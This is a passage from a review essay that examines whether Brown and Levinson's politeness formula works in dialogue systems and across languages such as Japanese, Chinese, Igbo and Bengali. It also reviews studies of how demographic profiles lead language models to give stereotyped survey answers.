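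Critics also questioned the fixed order of the strategies, because studies had found that negative politeness doesn't always seem more polite than positive politeness. The power rating is also debatable for a machine, because a user can always switch the system off, yet a tutoring program has a teacher's authority during the lesson.

Another example from André and colleagues concerns blame. A student who keeps giving wrong answers might hear "Why not try it again?" as sarcasm. If the software caused the failure, a cheerful promise to manage it together could offend, and an apology would be better. The formula uses only distance, power and imposition, so it can't account for who was at fault. André and colleagues therefore proposed that the system should choose a strategy based on the information it has about the person and the situation, and treat the formula as a default for when it has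 too little, rather than as a hard rule.

The paper describes a plan to compare the system with a version that ignored emotion, using sensors for heart rate, breathing, muscle activity and skin conductivity. It reports no results from users, so it shows how the formula could run in a dialogue system but not whether anyone would prefer the replies.

### British and Indian raters

POLLy (Politeness for Language Learning) generates conversations between two cooks making pasta and is intended for people learning English. In *How Rude Are You?*, Gupta, Walker and Romano (2007) tested its sentences on 11 British and 15 Indian native speakers of English, most of them students aged 20 to 30. The participants rated 84 sentences as if a cooking partner had said them, on a scale from 1 (excessively rude) through 3 (just right) to 5 (excessively overpolite).

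| Sentences | Bald on record | Positive politeness | Negative politeness | Off record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Bad news, such as burnt pasta | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.2 | Not tested |
| From a friend | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| From a stranger | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 1.7 |

Participants rated the first three strategies in the order that Brown and Levinson predict. Off-record requests should have been the most polite, but participants rated them the rudest. POLLy's hints were sentences like "someone should have washed the dishes", which sound like complaints. Gupta and colleagues attribute the result to their generator's limited range of hints. That is plausible, but a program that followed the formula would have reserved these sentences for its most delicate requests.

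Sentences seemed more polite from friends than from strangers. This fits the formula, in which greater distance calls for more politeness. However, the friends asked participants to chop onions and clean up a spill, while the strangers asked them to wash dishes and take out the rubbish, so some of the difference may come from the chores.

The evidence on imposition is weaker. Gupta and colleagues expected requests to be more threatening than bad news, and requests did get a lower average rating, 2.6 compared with 3.0. But only the requests included off-record sentences, which pulled their average down. Weighting the other three strategies equally gives averages of 2.8 for requests and 2.9 for bad news, so most of the difference disappears.

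Indian participants found the sentences more polite than British participants did, especially when the sentence was a request or came from a friend. The two groups nearly agreed on sentences from strangers, and both ranked the four strategies in the same order. If the pattern is real, a fixed correction for Indian users would be wrong for either friends or strangers, and a program would have to rate friendship differently in the two groups. A study of 26 people is a good reason to investigate this, but it is too small to support a rule about either country.

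The study measured reactions to particular phrases and didn't test whether the sum yields the right strategy. It didn't vary power, and POLLy chose at random among the wordings for each strategy. Gupta and colleagues list the equation's neglect of context as a limitation of the theory.

### Miller's etiquette model

Christopher Miller and his colleagues came closer to testing the formula's predictions. *A Computational Approach to Etiquette* (Miller, Wu and Funk, 2008) introduced a program that can score and interpret behaviour as well as recommend it. The program compares the threat of an act with the value of whatever the speaker does to soften it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a request has a threat of 7. If "could you" and an apology are together worth 7, the request should seem about right. If they are worth 3, it should seem rude, and if they are worth 12, it should seem overdone.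 In the model, the values for threats and softening differ by culture, but the method of comparing them stays the same.

Miller, Ott and colleagues report four experiments in *Politeness and Etiquette Modeling* (2011). Two compared the model's predictions with people's judgements of politeness, and two examined whether people followed instructions. The predictions matched American perceptions of politeness well, though the model explained the effects of social distance better than those of power. In some situations, instructions that people perceived as polite improved their mood, trust and compliance.

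The compliance findings are useful to anyone who designs software that gives instructions. But they are about how people respond to politeness, and would be just as true if a human writer had chosen the polite wording without a formula.

The weaker result for power is more relevant to the sum. One step of power may not have the same effect as one step of distance, or the power ratings may not have matched how participants saw the relationships. Either explanation would be a problem for the user in Dhaka, whose message to the manager depends largely on rank. In a stricter test, people would rate distance, power and imposition for many requests and write each request in their own words. Researchers could then check whether the plain sum predicts the wording as well as a weighted sum or a formula that lets the three factors interact.

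### A robot that becomes less formal

A 2025 model from Kansai University in Japan keeps only the distance term and recalculates it during a conversation. Japanese is a natural language for this because its grammar marks levels of politeness. The robot's distance from a user is

D = p / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

where p is a personality setting from 1 to 5, n is the number of pieces of information the two share, and each s is a similarity score from 0.1 to 1. As they learn more about each other, the total grows and the distance shrinks.

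The distance determines how many of every five utterances use negative politeness, which in Japanese tends to mean honorifics and indirect phrasing. The rest use positive politeness and a casual style.

| D | Negative politeness | Positive politeness |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.45 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 0.45 to 1.20 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 1.20 to 3.60 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Above 3.60 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

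For example, five shared facts with similarities of 0.5 add up to 2.5. With p at 1, the distance is 0.4, and the robot is entirely casual. With p at 5, the distance is 2, and most of its utterances are formal. This more reserved robot would need 23 such facts to become entirely casual. The researchers drew the cut-offs from a theory of how far apart people stand, even though D doesn't measure physical distance.

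The robot can also change p to match how formally the user speaks. Otherwise the distance could never increase, even after an argument, because shared information only accumulates. But without power and imposition in the formula, the robot would use the same mix of styles to ask for a glass of water as to ask for a large loan.

Twenty people in their twenties evaluated two sets of conversations between the robot and a simulated user, one with p at 1 and one with p at 5. GPT-4o wrote the dialogue. All participants found the conversations natural, and 70% correctly picked the one in which the distance shrank more. When asked which level of distance would suit them, 45% leaned towards one conversation, 40% towards the other, and 15% had no preference.

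The test shows that people can notice a change in the mix of strategies. Because the researchers had assigned the simulated users' preferences in advance, it doesn't show that the equation estimates anyone's actual sense of distance. The split over preferred distance is also a reason to avoid fixed rules. These participants were close in age and judged the same Japanese conversations, yet no single level of formality would have suited most of them.

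### Where a fixed rule fails

R depends on the culture, so someone has to supply its value to the program. Walker and colleagues wrote that developers would have to measure it for each culture, and that it should also depend on what the speaker wants. Their program gives asking for the salt the same R as asking for five dollars. Moving a deadline by three days may be routine in one office, with an R of 2, but may upset a client in another, with an R of 5. For the familiar boss, that difference raises the sum from 7 to 10, which is enough to change a plain order to negative politeness under Walker and colleagues' cut-offs. If both offices were in Dhaka, a national table of impositions would miss this difference.

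Knowing which language people speak isn't enough to set the values either. *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (2026) cites a comparison of British and Australian students' email requests to university staff. The British students showed deference, while the Australian students treated their lecturers as social equals and emphasised what they had in common. A developer could describe this as a difference in power, distance or choice of strategy, and the emails alone don't show which number to change.

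Roles can also change during a conversation. The user in Dhaka asks for more time, and the manager then asks the user to work on Saturday. The manager still has the higher rank but now needs a favour, so the user can be more direct about the deadline. A program that fixed the power rating at the start would keep producing apologies. Walker and colleagues hoped to let friendly remarks reduce the distance between characters as they talked, but their program kept each relationship fixed. The Kansai model updates distance but has no power rating.

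Rudeness can also be friendly. Two old colleagues may greet each other with insults, and if one suddenly said "Could you possibly", the other might wonder what was wrong. The formula treats an insult only as a threat to be softened, so it gives a program no basis for using one to show affection. Locher and Watts (2005) point out that Brown and Levinson's theory doesn't account for situations in which softening a threat isn't the priority, including rude and aggressive talk. It also leaves out behaviour that is appropriate but that nobody would call polite, which probably includes most office email. A writing assistant that applied the formula to a teasing message between friends might remove the joke and add an apology.

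## Whether the politeness formula holds across languages

Brown and Levinson developed their theory from three unrelated languages: English, Tamil and Tzeltal, a Mayan language of Mexico. They claimed that people everywhere have the two face wants and become more polite as distance, power or imposition increases. Park (2008), in *Linguistic Politeness and Face-Work in Computer-Mediated Communication, Part 1*, lists later studies of this claim in Japanese, Chinese, Korean, Igbo and other settings. A program that runs the formula relies on the stronger assumption that a single sum can select suitable words in any language, which could be false even if the claim about people is true.

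### Japanese forms that mark a relationship

The best-known objection comes from the linguists Yoshiko Matsumoto and Sachiko Ide. One of Matsumoto's examples is the sentence "Today is Saturday", which threatens nobody's face. As Pizziconi explains in *Re-examining Politeness, Face and the Japanese Language*, a Japanese speaker still has to choose a form of "is" that suits the listener:

- *Kyoo wa doyoobi da*, for example to a close friend
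- *Kyoo wa doyoobi desu*, to someone less close
- *Kyoo wa doyoobi de gozaimasu*, in very formal speech, such as to a customer

Every Japanese predicate can carry politeness marking. If politeness always served to soften a threat to face, every sentence would have to contain such a threat, which Matsumoto found implausible. She concluded that the forms acknowledge the relationship between the speakers. Her other main example is *doozo yoroshiku onegai shimasu*, which people say when they meet. It is polite even though it imposes on the other person by literally asking them for favourable treatment.

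Ide calls the principle behind such forms discernment (*wakimae* in Japanese), or choosing the form that social convention expects for the people and the setting. She contrasts it with volition, in which a speaker freely chooses strategies such as joking or seeking agreement. In *Roots of the wakimae aspect of linguistic politeness*, she connects discernment to the many Japanese expressions that mark context and to a sense of self that separates an ingroup from outsiders.

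Other linguists have replied that the formula can explain these forms, because distance and power still make the sum higher for a boss than for a friend even when an act imposes nothing. Japanese speakers also have more freedom than the examples suggest. Research on recorded conversations found that they often drop honorific forms even with seniors and strangers, and *Honorifics* treats such variability as the norm. Pizziconi notes that Japanese speakers, like English speakers, soften comments on another person's feelings. Instead of *Kimi wa hashagi sugi da* ("You are overexcited"), someone might say *Kimi, hashagi sugi ja nai no* ("Aren't you a bit overexcited?"). Such softening is hard to reconcile with Matsumoto's view that protecting individual territory is alien to Japanese culture.

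These replies show that Japanese speakers do choose strategies, but they don't justify adding distance, power and imposition into a single score. A student would normally use polite verb endings with a professor whether asking for a pen or a month's extension. The bigger request calls for more apology and explanation, not different endings. A program that uses the score to look up one level of politeness can't adjust the apology and explanation separately from the endings. Pizziconi, who defends much of the theory, also thinks Brown and Levinson emphasised individual calculation at the expense of fixed norms.

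### Chinese invitations and Igbo requests

Yueguo Gu argued that Chinese politeness involves lowering oneself and raising the other person. A speaker may ask *nín guìxìng?* ("What is your honourable surname?"), but the reply leaves out "honourable". Dimitrova-Galaczi notes that Gu added maxims about self-denigration and forms of address to an existing list of politeness maxims.

Invitations are a bigger problem for the formula. A Chinese host may invite a guest to dinner, hear a refusal and insist several times before the guest accepts. Each repetition puts more pressure on the guest, so in Brown and Levinson's terms it threatens the guest's negative face. Gu argued that such offers don't ordinarily threaten it. LuMing Mao explained the exchange through Chinese ideas of face, which concern a person's standing with others. *Miànzi* is roughly prestige, and *liǎn* is the respect a community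 gives someone for good character. By insisting, the host shows that the guest is worth the trouble.

Onuigbo Nwoye made a related argument about Igbo, a language of south-eastern Nigeria. *Nye m mmiri* means "Give me water", which Brown and Levinson would classify as bald on record. Nwoye argued that Igbo speakers seldom regard requests as impositions because people expect to share and to receive help in return. They often have to protect their group's reputation as well as their own.

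According to Haugh (2005), most critics who work on languages other than English object that negative face reflects an Anglo-American concern with autonomy. A defender can answer that the formula already allows for this because imposition depends on the culture, so a request for water can rate low in Igbo and high elsewhere. But if researchers lower the rating whenever people speak plainly, the formula can fit any result. They would need to measure imposition separately from the wording the formula is supposed to predict.

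Lowering the rating doesn't solve the problem of Chinese invitations either. If insisting makes an invitation polite, the host who presses hardest may be the most considerate. A program that responded to the pressure by only hinting at dinner would make the invitation sound half-hearted.

### When people disagree about what was polite

Gino Eelen and Richard Watts questioned whether politeness is a property of words. In *A Critique of Politeness Theories* (2001), Eelen argued that people call behaviour polite or rude when they have something at stake. Their judgements are part of the interaction, and linguists can't settle them by inspecting the sentence. Watts argued that no expression is inherently polite and that people dispute what counts as polite.

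The draft for the user in Dhaka reads, "If it suited you, perhaps the report could reach you on Friday." The manager may find this considerate, a colleague who thinks the manager has too much power may find it servile, and the user may find it routine. Labeling it "polite" favors one of these judgments over the others, and so does treating the average of several raters' scores as the correct answer.

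This objection is strong against a program that certifies a sentence as polite, but weaker against a claim about tendencies. In the test of POLLy's cooking conversations, British and Indian participants gave different ratings but ranked the four strategies in the same order. People can disagree about particular cases and still agree often enough for researchers to predict their average reactions.

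### Brown's defence and the cross-cultural experiments

Brown and Levinson anticipated some of this criticism. In their 1987 edition, they limited the universal part of face to a core of two wants and expected cultures to differ over which acts threaten face and whose face deserves special protection. *Politeness and language* (Brown, 2015) describes politeness as taking account of how other people feel they should be treated, including proper concern for their status and the relationship. This definition can accommodate much of what Ide calls discernment. *Politeness and impoliteness* (Brown, 2017) describes the study of politeness as something people negotiate in interaction as one of the major developments of the past forty years.

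These qualifications make the theory more plausible but leave a developer with less to program.

The best evidence for the formula comes from experiments that varied its three factors. Thomas Holtgraves and Joong-Nam Yang compared Americans and South Koreans in two papers. In the 1990 paper, participants rated how polite different request strategies were and how likely they would be to use them. In the 1992 paper, participants worded their own requests for situations that differed in power, distance and imposition. In both countries, requests generally became more polite as each factor increased. The written requests are especially useful evidence because participants weren't limited to phrases the researchers had chosen.

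Koreans and Americans weighted the factors differently, however. *Cultural Differences in Politeness as a Function of Status Relations* cites Holtgraves and Yang's finding that the other person's status affected Koreans more than Americans. *More Than Words* (Ambady, Koo and colleagues, 1996), which studied verbal and nonverbal politeness in both countries, also found that Koreans paid particular attention to the relationship. *Politeness in power-asymmetrical e-mail requests of Korean and American corporate employees* (2017) reports a similar pattern in simulated office emails, where power mattered more than familiarity to the Koreans and less so to the Americans.

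A developer could allow for this by giving each factor its own weight:

W = a · D + b · P + c · R

with a larger b for Koreans. But b would then be a national average, and applying it to one Korean user would be the level error again. Nor do the results support softer language for all Koreans, since a manager may write quite directly to a trainee.

In *Applicability of Brown and Levinson's Politeness Theory to a Non-Western Culture*, Kiyama and colleagues (2012) gave 110 Japanese students three situations and asked whether they would agree or disagree with what another person said. The other person was older or younger, and familiar or unfamiliar. The questionnaire left out wording so that honorific forms couldn't affect the results.

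The situation had the strongest influence on the answers, followed by whether the other person had just defended or blamed themselves. Power, distance and the participant's gender mattered only in some cases. In one situation, for example, a co-worker had left a window open and rain had ruined an expensive chair. When the co-worker claimed to have thought the participant had closed it, 64% of participants disagreed, and neither age nor familiarity made a significant difference.

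Kiyama and colleagues conclude that the formula applies to Japan. Their results count against the idea that rank dictates what Japanese people do, but they don't support adding up the factors. When the co-worker admitted fault, 58% of answers to a familiar co-worker protected that person's face, compared with 44% of answers to an unfamiliar one. Greater distance went with less consideration, the opposite of what the formula predicts. When a cousin blamed the participant for arriving late at a wedding party, however, women contradicted a familiar cousin more often than an unfamiliar one, as the formula predicts, so a fixed positive weight on distance can't fit both results.

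### Japanese dialogues scored by a language model

*A Quantitative Verification of Politeness Theory Using Large Language Models* (Takahashi and Usami, 2025) tested the formula on 120 recorded Japanese conversations containing 25,844 utterances. Takahashi and Usami set distance and power by hand from information about the speakers. GPT-4o-mini rated each utterance from 1 to 5 for imposition and, with a separate prompt, for politeness. The sum of distance, power and imposition correlated significantly with politeness in 98 of the 120 conversations, although the paper's breakdown by type of conversation adds up to 102. Takahashi and Usami conclude that the formula holds for many real conversations.

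The dialogues average 215 utterances, so even a weak correlation of about 0.13 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

The correlations also test less of the formula than they seem to. Distance is the same throughout a dialogue, so it can't affect the correlation. Between friends, both speakers have a power rating of 3, and the sum is always imposition plus 6. The result for those conversations shows only that GPT-4o-mini rates utterances as more polite when it also rates them as more of an imposition.

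Those two ratings aren't independent, since one model produces both from the same words. Respectful wording might lead the model to rate a request as a bigger imposition. Listeners' short responses also create a correlation. "Uh-huh" imposes nothing and is informal, so it gets 1 on both scales, and such responses are very common in Japanese conversation.

The power ratings add another problem. The formula uses the hearer's power, so the rating should be high when a student addresses a teacher. Takahashi and Usami give the student 1 and the teacher 5. They also give 4 to a speaker who is older than the listener and 2 to one who is younger. The paper includes 13 utterances from a request as an example, in which the person asking has a power rating of 4 and the other person says little more than "uh-huh". Recalculating the correlation for those utterances shows how much it depends on these choices:

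| Calculation | Correlation between the sum and politeness |
|---|---|
| Both speakers, with the published ratings | 0.91 |
| Only the person making the request | 0.50 |
| Both speakers, with power as the formula defines it | −0.02 |

Thirteen utterances can't show what would happen in the whole collection. The published correlations also may not have used the full sum. With these ratings, the sum can't be below 5, but the paper's averages for it range from 1.44 to 2.33, which would be plausible for imposition alone.

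The data contain some evidence about distance. Women meeting for the first time had an average politeness rating of 3.38, compared with 2.29 for female friends. This fits the formula, but it fits Ide's account equally well, because Japanese convention calls for polite verb endings with strangers.

When a language model scores both variables, a correlation between them can show that the model's two judgements go together and can suggest conversations worth examining. Testing the theory would require ratings from separate sources. One group of Japanese speakers could rate the imposition from a neutral description of each request, such as "asks for a three-day extension", while another group rated the actual wording.

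### Polite by one measure and wrong by another

A general measure of politeness can miss violations of local custom. *We Politely Insist* (Nikta Gohari Sadr and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on *taarof*, a Persian system of ritual courtesy in which, for example, a taxi driver may say the ride is free and the passenger is supposed to insist on paying. By a standard politeness metric, 84.5% of the answers were polite, but only 41.7% were culturally correct. At least 42.8% of the answers were therefore polite by the metric but wrong by Persian custom.

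Replying "Thank you, that's very kind of you" would be polite, but it would leave the driver unpaid. A more polite reply wouldn't help, because the mistake is accepting the offer. The politeness formula can't prevent this mistake because it doesn't determine which act the situation calls for.

Even in English, models and people use different politeness strategies. In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, Haoran Zhao and Robert Hawkins had 156 people and three language models write feedback on performances such as a piano piece. The instructions asked for feedback that was informative, kind or both, or set no goal. Another 156 people compared the replies and preferred the models' replies in 66% of trials.

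The models nevertheless relied too heavily on negative politeness, including when people preferred to build rapport. Zhao and Hawkins contrast "I'm somewhat concerned that this approach might not be optimal" with a reply that begins "I love your creativity here". The first could seem cold to someone hoping for encouragement. In a multiple-choice version, models also sometimes softened bad news when the goal was purely to inform.

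The evaluators' preference for the models' replies and the criticism of the models' strategies can both be right. Evaluators compared single replies to invented situations, and a hedge that sounds thoughtful once may become tiresome in every message. The three models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, are well behind current ones, so the size of the difference may have changed. Still, the results suggest that a directive to be more polite could add hedges to drafts that already have too many.

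Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *No Universal Courtesy*, tested how users' tone affects the quality of models' answers. Their collection, PLUM, has 1,500 prompts in English, Hindi and Spanish, covering positive and negative politeness, blunt requests and two kinds of rudeness. Five models answered each prompt three times, with no earlier conversation, after a polite conversation and after a rude one, for a total of 22,500 answers.

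Polite prompts improved the average quality of answers by up to 11%, but the best tone depended on the language. Courteous or direct prompts worked best in English, deferential and indirect ones in Hindi, and assertive ones in Spanish. The results also varied with the model and the earlier conversation.

The study measured what helps a model answer well, not how Hindi or Spanish speakers want to be addressed, so it doesn't support a rule that an assistant should be deferential in Hindi and assertive in Spanish. The differences between languages might come from the models' training data, and they are a reason to test each language separately.

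### When the difference is in the words

An apparent difference in politeness is sometimes a difference in meaning. *Minding the Politeness Gap in Cross-cultural Communication* (Machino, Hofer and colleagues, 2025) studied how British and American people interpret words such as "quite" and "very". In the first experiment, 49 people read short scenes and judged how strongly the speaker meant a remark such as "You've been very helpful." British participants took "very" as stronger than Americans did. They also took "quite" as weaker, but only with negative descriptions such as "difficult".

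One possible explanation is that the British expect more polite understatement and interpret words accordingly. To test this, Machino and colleagues gave the same descriptions to a narrator, who had nobody to be polite to. The difference for "very" disappeared, but the difference for "quite" remained. They then collected politeness ratings and built a model of a speaker who balances three aims:

U = φᵢ · Uᵢ + φₛ · Uₛ − C

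where Uᵢ is how well the words convey the speaker's meaning, Uₛ how kind they sound, and C the cost of adding a word. The weights φᵢ and φₛ represent how much the speaker cares about being informative and being kind. Listeners in the model work backwards from the words to what the speaker probably meant.

Machino and colleagues let different parts of the model vary between the two countries and compared the results using AIC, a measure of fit (lower is better) that penalises extra parameters.

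| What differs between Britain and the United States | AIC |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 22,530 |
| Weight on kindness | 22,532 |
| Weight on being informative, and cost of extra words | 22,507 |
| Meaning of "quite" | 22,485 |
| Everything | 22,448 |

Letting the weight on kindness differ between the two countries didn't improve the fit at all, but letting the meaning of "quite" differ did. The model in which everything differs has the lowest AIC, while the model in which only "quite" differs has the lowest BIC, which penalises complexity more heavily. The study was small and covered only five words like "quite", so it doesn't show that British and American politeness norms are the same.

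A norm module could correct the wrong thing. Suppose an American employee writes to a British manager that a Tuesday deadline will be "quite difficult", meaning very difficult. The manager may think the problem is minor. A module that treated British readers as more sensitive to politeness might soften the message further and make the misunderstanding worse. Replacing "quite" with "very", or stating how many more days the work needs, would be more useful.

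### From a tendency to a choice of words

The experiments support using distance, power and imposition as a checklist. If a user asks a manager for three days and later asks the same manager for three weeks, the second request probably needs more explanation and more room for the manager to refuse. That prediction compares two requests within one relationship and one language, so it doesn't depend on a universal scale. It is only a tendency, as the Japanese answers about the damaged chair show.

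The sum leaves out facts that an assistant needs to choose its words. If the user in Dhaka writes in Bengali, the assistant has to choose among three words for "you": *apni* (respectful), *tumi* (familiar) and *tui* (intimate or contemptuous). The verb endings have to match. The user in Vienna faces a similar choice in German between *Sie* and *du*.

Suppose the user in Dhaka calls an old friend *tui* and wants to borrow a lot of money. The imposition rating is at its maximum, so the formula's total rises and the program selects a more polite level. If that level included *apni*, the friend might think the user was angry or joking. A careful Bengali speaker would keep *tui* and soften the request differently, perhaps by explaining the emergency and making it easy to say no. The right pronoun depends on what the friends already call each other, not on the size of the loan. An assistant can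 learn this from their earlier messages or by asking.

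## What group profiles do to language models' answers

A developer can give a language model a group profile, such as "35, university degree, engineer, Asia, middle class, not an immigrant", and let the model infer what it implies, rather than look up a score or add up ratings. That profile fits the user in Dhaka, but also many people in Osaka and Tehran.

Researchers have mostly used surveys to study how group profiles affect language models' answers. They give a model a person's profile, have it answer survey questions as that person would, and compare its answers with the person's own. A norm module instead has to decide how to speak to the user, but if it passes a profile to a language model, it relies on the same inference from a label to what the person is like. The survey studies are direct evidence about that inference, but they bear on the tone of the resulting message only by analogy.

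### A thousand people and 55 questions

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, took 1,000 respondents from the 2017–2022 wave of the World Values Survey and 55 questions, five from each of eleven topics. Seven models answered the questions under three conditions:

- No profile: the model answers from its "general perspective", so every user gets the same answers.
- Profile: the prompt lists the person's age, education, occupation, continent, socioeconomic status and immigration status.
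- Dialogue: the model reads a conversation of up to five turns about careers or investments, then answers on the user's behalf.

Zhong and colleagues used two main measures. Accuracy is the correlation between the model's 55 answers and the person's own, averaged over people. The homogenization rate is the share of people for whom the model's answers, taken together, are closer to their group's centre than their own answers are. The centre is the median answer to each question among people of, say, the same age or education. As a human baseline, they replaced the model's answers with those of another member of the same group, which gave a rate of about 50%.

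| Model | Accuracy, no profile | Accuracy, profile | Accuracy, dialogue | Users pulled, profile | Users pulled, dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 0.599 | 83.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 0.557 | 80.8% | 32.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 0.532 | 79.8% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 0.585 | 69.4% | 46.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 0.581 | 66.9% | 52.4% |
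| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 0.540 | 55.3% | 43.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.493 | 28.0% | 19.5% |

Profiles made five of the seven models more accurate, and those five pulled 55% to 83% of users towards their group's centre. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the gains come from replacing individuals with group prototypes, which they call "alignment by stereotyping". In both the Llama and Qwen families, the larger model was more accurate with a profile and pulled more users.

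### How much pull an accurate guess would show

The 50% baseline is a poor standard for judging a prediction. If two people come from the same group, each is equally likely to be closer to the group's centre, so the rate has to be about 50% whatever the people are like. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a model that knows only someone's demographics, because the model has to guess.

Suppose five members of a group answer 2, 4, 6, 7 and 9 on a ten-point question. Always guessing the median, 6, gives an average error of 2 points. Copying the answer of a randomly chosen member gives an average error of 2.7 points. Random copying matches the human baseline but is less accurate. Across 55 questions, always guessing the median would pull practically everyone towards the centre, for a rate close to 100%. A rate of 83.2% therefore can't show by itself that a model stereotypes more than its information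 warrants.

Zhong and colleagues found that six of the seven models gave less varied answers within a group than people did, with standard deviations between 0.49 and 0.75 of the human figure. But if a profile explains 10% of the variance in people's answers, the best possible guesses have a standard deviation of only √0.1, or 0.32, of the human figure, so by that standard the models' answers varied too much.

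Another measure in the study separates stereotyping from sensible guessing more clearly. It divides the distance between groups in the model's answers by the distance between the same groups in the survey. An accurate guesser would score about 1, and a model that exaggerates group differences would score higher. Four models exaggerated them, with QwQ-32B scoring 1.77, Qwen2.5-72B 1.46, and DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-7B 1.40 each. Llama-3.1-70B was close to 1, and GPT-5.1 scored 0.95 even though it pulled 80.8% of users towards the centre. The study therefore gives good evidence of excessive stereotyping for some models but none for GPT-5.1, the newest one it tested.

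Zhong and colleagues also ran permutation tests, shuffling the group labels 10,000 times, so that a pensioner might be counted in the youngest group, and recalculating the rate each time. In the five models that gained accuracy, the real rate was higher than at least 95% of the shuffled rates for all six attributes. This rules out that the models just gave moderate answers close to every group's centre. They could still have been guessing accurately, since a statistical model that perfectly predicted each group's median would also pass.

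The tests also don't show how much of the pull depends on the person's group. The paper reports how many standard deviations separate the real rate from the shuffled ones, an average of 5.36 for Qwen2.5-72B, but not the shuffled rates themselves. If the shuffled rates varied about as much as a percentage based on 1,000 independent people, the standard deviation would be roughly 1.2 points and the gap about 6 points. Randomly assigned groups would then still have produced a rate of around 77%. This is a rough estimate, but the result for Qwen2.5-7B is consistent with it. That model pulled 69.4% of users, but its rate was significantly above the shuffled ones for only three of the six attributes.

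The paper argues that improved accuracy can't explain the pull towards the centre, because profiles made Qwen2.5-7B less accurate and it still pulled users that way. That is a fair point about Qwen2.5-7B, but it is one of the two models whose pull the permutation tests did not tie to all six attributes. The five models with a clear group effect all became more accurate with profiles.

With profiles, those five models scored between 0.605 and 0.617, up from between 0.336 and 0.584. Their scores may have converged because they were all close to the limit of what six demographic facts can predict. Zhong and colleagues don't report the accuracy of always answering with the group's median, which would help to settle this.

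The innocent explanation is only partly reassuring for a norm module, because even a model that uses a profile as well as possible will treat the user in Dhaka as a typical Asian engineer.

### What the dialogues changed

All seven models pulled fewer users towards the centre after a dialogue than with a profile. For GPT-5.1, the rate fell from 80.8% to 32.4%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a short list of labels triggers a group prototype, while a conversation adds details about the individual to the same facts.

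They also cut the career dialogues short for three models and 200 users:

| Model | Profile | One turn | Three turns | Five turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 81.3% | 85.1% | 80.5% | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78.7% | 61.6% | 56.8% | 36.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 83.9% | 77.3% | 73.7% | 72.9% |

The user's first turn contains 71% of the demographic keywords. GPT-5.1 responded to one or three turns of conversation much as it did to a profile, but its responses changed abruptly with more turns. A developer can't assume that a few messages will override a group label, or that two models will respond to those messages in the same way.

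A weaker pull towards the group's centre didn't necessarily make answers more accurate for the individual. Four of the seven models, including GPT-5.1, were less accurate after a dialogue than with no information about the user. Answers can move away from the centre in any direction, and most directions don't bring them closer to the individual.

This is unsurprising, because GPT-5 wrote the user's side of the dialogues from the demographic profile, not from the respondent's survey answers. In one example, a 57-year-old clerk in Serbia asks which short course would raise his pay fastest and asks the chatbot to "be straight". GPT-5 invented the bluntness. It may suit some Serbian clerks, but it contains no information about the man who answered the survey, so a model that took it into account could only match him by luck.

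As a check, Zhong and colleagues used 80 real conversations between people and chatbots. With these, three of four models gave answers significantly further from the group centres than they did with a profile. Using real messages is an improvement, but the check measured only distance from the centre, not whether the answers came closer to what those people believed.

In a last experiment, Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 a profile and statements drawn from the respondent's survey answers, such as "this user strongly values family". The pull rose from 81.4% to 93.3%. They treat this as a preliminary warning that an assistant's memory of a user could strengthen stereotypes. The rise could equally mean that the model was guessing better, because a cautious guess based on partial knowledge still tends to lie between the person's answer and the group's. An accuracy figure would have distinguished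 the two explanations, but they give none for this experiment.

### Whether the answer follows the label or the person

Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, used a different design to separate the effect of having a profile from the effect of having the right one. They gave fourteen models eight earlier answers from a respondent to one of two US surveys and had the models predict other answers. They then added the respondent's own demographic record, a randomly chosen respondent's record, or nothing. They also fitted a conventional statistical model to the same information, providing a benchmark of a kind that *Alignment by Stereotyping* lacks.

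Once a model had the earlier answers, the demographic record added little to its predictions about individuals. Someone's answers to eight questions already help a good deal in predicting how they will answer a ninth.

Wang and colleagues also sorted the answers by the profile in the prompt instead of the person's real group. For example, a prompt might pair a Catholic respondent's earlier answers with an atheist's profile. The model's predictions should then resemble those of a Catholic with those answers if it relied on the person's earlier answers, and an atheist's if it relied on the profile. The differences between groups depended more on the profile. A survey company could easily miss this, because a model that follows profiles will reproduce known group differences when the profiles are correct.

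This finding is more serious for norm modules than the homogenization rate. A model given only a profile may answer like the group because that is its best guess, but these models also had direct evidence about the person. If a module assigned the Norwegian engineer in Dhaka to the wrong group, the wrong label could still affect the result after several informative messages.

The two studies disagree on one point, the size of the differences between groups. Four of the models in the first study exaggerated these differences, while Wang and colleagues found that models made groups look more alike than they are. Their models preserved differences in circumstances, such as savings and debts, but flattened or reversed differences in attitudes, most of all for religion and ethnic origin. Both results may be right, because one study compared people around the world and the other compared Americans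 who had already answered eight questions. The two errors would call for opposite corrections, so a developer would need to know which one their own model makes.

Models can produce varied answers when the prompt contains varied information. Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, generated 93,312 characters from every combination of ten attitudes, including religiosity, trust and national pride. The characters' survey answers spread much more widely across a standard map of values than country averages do. Some of this spread was inevitable because the design gave rare combinations the same weight as common ones, and because averages always lie closer together than individuals. Still, the result suggests that demographic profiles produce a narrow range of answers largely because they contain so little information.

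### Training on survey answers

The systems described so far add information to a prompt while they are running. Developers can also build cultural knowledge into a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on chosen examples. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned six small models on the World Values Survey answers of 20 people from each of 14 countries. In a second version, they left out the United States and Australia.

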